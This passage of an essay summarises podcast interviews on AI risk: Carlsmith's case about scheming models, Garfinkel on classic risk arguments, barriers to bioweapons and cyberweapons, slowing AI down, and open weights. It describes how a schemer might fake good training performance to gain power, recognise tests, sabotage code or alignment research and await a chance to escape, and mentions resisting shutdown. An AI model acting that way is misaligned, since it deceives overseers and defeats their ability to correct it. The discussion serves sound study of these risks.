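All four can be dangerous, even the training saint if the developers have rewarded the wrong thing. But in Hear This Idea's *Joe Carlsmith on Scheming AI*, Carlsmith explained why he fears schemers most. If researchers offer a gold star to a model that likes all gold, it will take the star, whereas a schemer would suspect a test. A schemer might also sabotage its work, for instance by hiding weaknesses in a company's code or doing bad research on alignment. Cohen's agent cares only about reward, but it might still be a schemer, because Carlsmith says that a model that wants reward over all time,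 and not just within the episode, is likely to become one.

Scheming has three requirements:

- The model has *situational awareness*, meaning that it understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the episode.
- It concludes that earning reward now will help it or other AIs gain power, and that this will serve its goals.

Carlsmith also assumes that the model makes and carries out plans in pursuit of goals, which is roughly the premise Grace questioned first. He said that otherwise scheming would be a very odd thing for a model to learn from being rewarded for good behaviour.

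He expects situational awareness in models that do real work with access to the internet, but is less sure of the rest. A model trained to do science might develop a general desire to learn things, and only later realise that this gave it a reason to scheme. But training penalises any goal that leads a model to give up reward now for something later. Developers might still create long-term goals deliberately. Someone who wants an AI to make as much money as possible over a year won't want to spend a year on every training run, so they may use short tasks to teach it to plan far ahead.

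Even a model with such a goal might gain little by scheming. To show how training might change the goal, Carlsmith imagines spending a million years stacking bricks in a desert to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He might end up caring mainly about bricks. Carlsmith also credits Grace with the objection that a schemer's goals might drift during training, since any other goal that led to scheming would produce the same behaviour. And a model too weak to escape would have to pass its goals on to a more powerful successor, which might be difficult.

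### Would training produce a schemer?

The counting argument is that a model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without scheming, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer. On this view, there are more possible schemers, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith doesn't accept this version because training may favour one kind of model regardless of how many possible models of each kind there are. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, you can't infer much about where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument, the weaker claim that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training will avoid it.

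Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. There are far more ways for a network to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones than to learn the real pattern, so by the same reasoning networks should nearly always fail on new examples. But they cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of 100 million problems, even though almost every function that fits those 992 gets most of the others wrong. Larger networks can represent even more bad solutions, yet they usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possible outcome of training as equally likely, and they think the hazy version makes this mistake.

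Carlsmith, who had commented on a draft of the essay, took the objection seriously in the interview. He said he had become somewhat less confident in the counting argument and might have to abandon it. But he thought that whatever stops networks from memorising might also favour schemers. A common explanation for why networks don't memorise is that training favours simple solutions. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a model that shares human values needs a complicated goal.

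The parody shows that we can't work out which model training will produce just by counting the possible ones, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Researchers can detect memorisation by testing a network on new problems, but a capable schemer would pass many of those tests too. The success of ordinary training is therefore weaker evidence about a model's motives than about its ability to add.

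Carlsmith acknowledges that the simplicity argument also has problems. A model doesn't need complicated goals to avoid being a schemer, since its goal might be as simple as getting gold coins. Any model capable of scheming must already understand honesty, human values and its own training, so adopting one of these as a goal might only require pointing to an existing representation. Carlsmith estimates that this might take about 50 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a model with a trillion.

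Carlsmith's strongest argument against scheming is that it takes extra work. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its long-term goal, avoid traps, and watch for chances to escape. If it sabotages anything, it also has to keep its story consistent. Carlsmith compares this to playing the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, which he finds more tiring than playing an honest villager.

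He makes a rough comparison between the extra thinking that scheming requires and the parameters that a simpler goal would save. If a model can perform 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence and needs ten of them to decide to scheme, it loses 0.1 per cent of its thinking. Representing a complicated concept such as honesty might take only a millionth of its parameters, so the proportion a schemer would save by having a simpler goal is a thousand times smaller. But this compares thinking time with storage space, and it isn't clear how to weigh one against the other. The calculation also looks less reassuring for reasoning models, since ten extra steps would be a smaller share of their thinking. If they have to do that reasoning in text that people can read, however, scheming becomes harder to hide.

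Training can also find a goal that doesn't lead to scheming even when such goals are very rare. Suppose 2^100 goals (about 10^30) led to scheming for every one that didn't. If each update to the model halved the remaining possibilities, a hundred updates would be enough to find the exception. This would help only if training selected against schemers.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming, meaning that a model performs well in training in substantial part to gain power, at about 25 per cent. He assumed that the model is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, and that developers train it with methods like those of 2023 on long, varied, real-world tasks. Someone who thought advanced models had only an even chance of meeting these conditions would get about 12 per cent from this route. Carlsmith called the 25 per cent figure a gut judgement,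 and his estimate had fallen slightly by the March 2024 interview.

He hoped experiments would settle more of the question than further theory could. A model that reasons about how training will change it shows situational awareness, but that alone doesn't make it a schemer. Researchers would also need evidence that it cared about something beyond the episode and was performing well in order to gain power. They could look for this by studying the model's internal workings, setting traps, or credibly offering it something it wanted in exchange for revealing its goals. A schemer that acted too early might get caught, and researchers could then study how it came about. If it waited too long, its own useful work might help people solve alignment before it had a chance to act.

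## Misuse, AI policy and the case for slowing down

Cohen and Carlsmith each examined one route to catastrophe in detail. Ben Garfinkel, then acting director of GovAI, reviewed the arguments that first led people to worry about AI, and thought some of them had become less convincing. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage, compared with Grace's 19 per cent. But he still considered loss of control over AI the most important AI risk to work on for anyone who cares about the long term.

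### The classic arguments

Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) had published an earlier interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, and Righetti wanted to know how his views had changed since. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel broke the case made in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky that fed into it, into three steps:

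1. An AI system will rather suddenly become far more capable than anything before it, and able to take power if it tries.
2. However intelligent it is, such a system could in principle have goals that no person would want it to pursue. This is the *orthogonality thesis*.
3. Most of the goals it might have would give it reasons to harm people. This is *instrumental convergence*. A machine can't count the grains of sand in North America if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stop them.

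Garfinkel accepted the second step but thought the first was poorly supported. As he remembered it, the classic texts described something like the economy growing a thousandfold in a day, though he allowed that he might be exaggerating. The growth would come from an AI that rewrites its own code, becomes a better programmer, and rewrites it again. Modern systems instead get their abilities mostly from long training runs that use a lot of computing power and data, and Garfinkel thought people wouldn't care much if a leading developer's training code leaked. Progress could still be very fast if AI sped up research into better training methods, but that is a different argument and needs its own evidence.

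The third step has a gap. Even if most possible systems would resist shutdown, developers don't pick systems at random. Most possible aeroplane designs have some of the windows open, but nobody builds airliners that way. Garfinkel also imagined training a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track. Most of its possible journeys continue past the fork, and a million extra forks would add many more, but they wouldn't make it any harder to train the toy to stop. Belrose and Pope later made much the same objection to the counting argument for scheming. Moorhouse found these analogies a bit hand-wavy too, and suggested that abstract arguments shouldn't change anyone's views very much in either direction.

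Garfinkel was more interested in what happens when developers penalise a system every time it does something violent. The system might come to dislike violence, or it might learn to avoid violence only while somebody can stop it. He looked for evidence in human evolution, which sometimes rewarded killing and still left most people strongly averse to it. The aversion even covers cases that evolution hardly ever punished, such as killing a chimpanzee for ten dollars with nobody watching. Developers could penalise violence much more consistently than evolution did. But evolution also produced psychopaths, and a few people who care about digital minds in distant galaxies, which nobody would have predicted from what helped our ancestors survive. Garfinkel thought this history should reassure people who are very frightened of AI and worry those who are very calm about it.

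He expected further scrutiny to weaken the case for catastrophe, but thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance that someone would fill its gaps and find it sound. If catastrophe would then be 50 per cent likely, the overall risk is 5 per cent, which is about what he estimated.

He thought some other harms were more likely, including damage to democracy once people's labour has lost its value, but he prioritised safety because he could see how people might change the outcome. Someone in the Near East in 10,000 BC who foresaw that farming would lead to autocratic empires could have done very little about it. Even a 5,000-year moratorium would have ended once someone started farming. AI safety is more hopeful because nobody wants a system that does what no one intended. If researchers find reliable ways to make AI safe, or to tell when it isn't, developers will probably use them. Whether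 that happens in time depends partly on how many people work on it.

Guive Assadi's interview was about the kind of problem Garfinkel thought hardest to influence. Assadi argues that competition could produce a future few people would choose, even if no AI is misaligned. If armies and companies run by AI beat those that wait for human decisions, each country might hand over more control than it wants to because its rivals are doing the same. Better alignment would only make handing over control easier. An agreement could prevent this, but it would have to hold indefinitely, which was also the problem with a moratorium on farming.

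### Biological weapons

AI that does what its users ask can also help them do harm. In the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that policymakers overestimate how easy biological weapons are to make, partly because they reason from nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, so governments ask who can get them. Biological materials and equipment have many peaceful uses and are much easier to obtain, so by the same test the weapons look easy to make. She thought the real barrier was knowledge, especially *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down.

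One of her examples, from outside weapons research, is about measuring the quality of sapphire. Soviet scientists reported measurements during the Cold War that Western laboratories couldn't match, and some Western scientists thought they were lying. After the Soviet Union broke up, a former Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his colleagues there the method. It involved hanging the sapphire from a thread, which the Soviets had greased with oil from their own skin. Even after seeing it done, the British took about a year to get the same results.

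Weapons programmes ran into similar trouble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The Americans said they had needed about two decades to understand the organisms they were working with. In the Soviet Union, one institute sent another a sample and 400 pages of documents. The second institute tried for two years to reproduce the work and failed, then needed three more years with the original scientists on site. Secrecy makes such work harder because it keeps colleagues from talking and leads governments to promote people for loyalty. South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) concludes that such programmes rarely achieve the expected results, whatever governments spend on them. Righetti wasn't entirely reassured, because the next group to try might be better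 managed.

She doubted that AI would remove the barrier. New tools need new expertise to solve the problems they create, according to a summary of the interview by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. A beginner whose experiment fails can't tell whether the tool or their own mistake caused the failure. Righetti suggested an automated assistant that could look at a dish of cells and say whether they were healthy, but she didn't think a machine could capture that kind of skill. She would worry more about technology that made living organisms behave predictably, although she thought this would remove only one of many obstacles.

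In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of what those models could do for beginners. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who by her own account start much further ahead, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. The models are also well over a year old. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic (September 2026) treated that newer model as reaching its risk threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

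### Cyberattacks

In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets made a similar case about hacking, except that he thought some hacking was easy. Someone who has taken a single course can carry out an attack if they don't much mind whom it hits or when. Producing a particular effect on a particular target at a set time is far harder. Smeets compared this to stealing a handbag from a car. A thief on a quiet, dark street only needs a hammer, but one who has to take the bag at 2 pm, from a moving car with a given number plate, needs a whole operation.

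After more than a decade, the standard example of a sophisticated cyberattack is still Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme that journalists attribute to the United States and Israel. It required hackers, nuclear specialists and a replica of the plant. Russian hackers have years of practice on real targets, but they failed in an attempt to attack Ukraine's power grid after the 2022 invasion. Some Western military units have never carried out a real attack, often because the law doesn't let them operate in peacetime.

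Smeets divides what a military hacking force needs into people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He ranks people first and previously unknown flaws perhaps last, because most operations use flaws that the software's maker already knows about. Righetti objected that two of the most destructive attacks on record, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, relied on exploits leaked from American intelligence. Smeets agreed that they would probably have done much less damage without the leak, but said that hackers had caused plenty of serious harm without using unknown flaws. He also had no doubt that the United States could cause havoc if it wanted to, which suggests that the absence of worse attacks is partly due to restraint.

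If Smeets is right about people, AI that finds new flaws matters less than AI that can do a skilled operator's job, such as working out how an unfamiliar network functions and recovering when a step goes wrong. AI already helps to find flaws. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown one in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Smeets pointed out that an attacker who has found a flaw must still avoid detection and decide what to do once inside. But his ranking is less comforting about indiscriminate attacks, which he considered easy, because a flaw in widely used software is ideal for them. AI will probably lower the barriers to hacking before the barriers to biology, because an agent can often retry an attack in seconds, while a failed experiment can waste weeks or months.

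### The case for slowing down

In the second half of her interview on Hear This Idea, Grace argued that if something might kill you, it is good to have longer to deal with it. She thought more time would let researchers make progress on alignment, let people notice problems as they appeared, and make it less likely that one company or system would suddenly gain far more power than everyone else. She had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models.

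A common reply is that AI is an arms race, so whoever slows down loses. Grace doubted this, because the winner of an ordinary arms race doesn't risk being killed by the prize. An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose racing gives you a 50 per cent chance of beating your rival and a 30 per cent chance that AI destroys you both, while holding back lowers those chances to 20 and 10 per cent. Winning safely counts as 1 and disaster as 0.

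| Value to you of your rival winning safely | If you race | If you hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.455 | 0.396 |

Holding back is slightly better in the first case and clearly worse in the second. Whether racing makes sense therefore depends on how much you fear your rival as well as how much you fear AI. Grace suggested that the United States might slow down without waiting for China, since giving up an apparent advantage would show that it believed the danger was real.

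Garfinkel agreed that commercial pressure makes companies less careful, and thought Microsoft and Google had released their chatbots too early because of it. But he couldn't imagine a company releasing a product that it believed had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Two companies in that position would ask the government to stop them both. He found it much easier to imagine a company dismissing a speculative risk of 0.25 per cent. Rival countries are in a worse position, because no higher authority can enforce an agreement between them.

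People have held back valuable technologies before. Grace pointed to medicine, where regulators delay useful treatments over what can seem like minor concerns, and to genetic engineering. In the 1970s, some biologists worried that certain experiments might spread cancer through a common gut bacterium and called for a moratorium, which scientists observed even though many objected. The Asilomar conference then set safety rules for different classes of experiment. Grace wasn't sure how dangerous the experiments were, so the episode is stronger evidence that scientists can pause than that pausing prevented a disaster. The scientists also had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

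Hardware is a harder problem for Grace's proposal. If developers stop training larger models while chips keep getting cheaper, the first model after the pause may be a much bigger jump, which is one of the things a slowdown should prevent. The most careful developers could also lose their lead during a pause. Grace conceded that a six-month pause on its own might be worse than none, but saw it as a step towards a much longer one. She didn't trust a leading company to stop voluntarily at the critical moment. Moorhouse worried that people would stop listening if they paused early and nothing terrible happened. Grace replied that social capital is more like a bet than a budget, because people who slow AI down once and turn out to have been right will find it easier the next time. Her argument depends on the first pause leading to others, and a long pause would also have to limit hardware.

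### From threats to practical goals

In his interview, Michael Aird describes a way to connect large worries like these to work a person could do. He distinguishes *threat models*, which describe how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, from *theories of victory*, which describe how humanity might avoid one. *Intermediate goals* are narrower achievements that would make a theory of victory more likely to come true.

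To take Garfinkel's concerns as an example, the threat model might be that a company under commercial pressure releases a dangerous system because it wrongly thinks the system is safe. A matching theory of victory is that governments require independent safety tests, and developers hold back any system that fails until researchers can fix it. Intermediate goals would then include developing tests that work and training enough people to run them.

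Laying out the steps makes it easier to see where a plan could fail. If a scheming model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, more testers won't help much, and it would be better to study models' internal workings. If the threat is the competition that Assadi describes, the outcome could be bad even if every system passes its tests. The work also needs an unusual mix of knowledge. Garfinkel was fairly confident in 2023 that fewer than ten people understood both how to draft American legislation and the risks from very advanced AI.

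### Open weights

Policies that rely on a company controlling its model don't work once anyone can download it. Elizabeth Seger discussed what "open source" means for AI in her interview. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) lets other people run and modify it, but doesn't necessarily give them the training data or the code needed to rebuild it. Moorhouse and Righetti wrote in the episode notes that Seger had referred to an early draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition, and that a later draft distinguished the parts of a model much more clearly.

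Open weights are useful for safety research because people outside the company can study the model directly. But the company can't take the weights back once it releases them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. If it instead sells access to a model on its own computers, it can ban a user or repair a faulty safeguard. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper for GovAI, Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of releasing some models would soon outweigh the benefits. They thought developers shouldn't open-source those models, at least initially, and should look for other ways to provide the same benefits.

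The harm from releasing a model depends largely on what it adds to what people can already do. Righetti had told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that a tool that helps the few people who could already make a weapon matters less than one that helps people who otherwise couldn't. Releasing a model does little extra harm if equally capable ones are already available, but a great deal if it removes a barrier that defenders were relying on.

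By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. That lead gives governments and companies a chance to find out what a closed model can do before people can download something similar, but little time to prepare. Safeguards on closed models will therefore mostly delay misuse unless the developers of open models also hold back their most dangerous systems.
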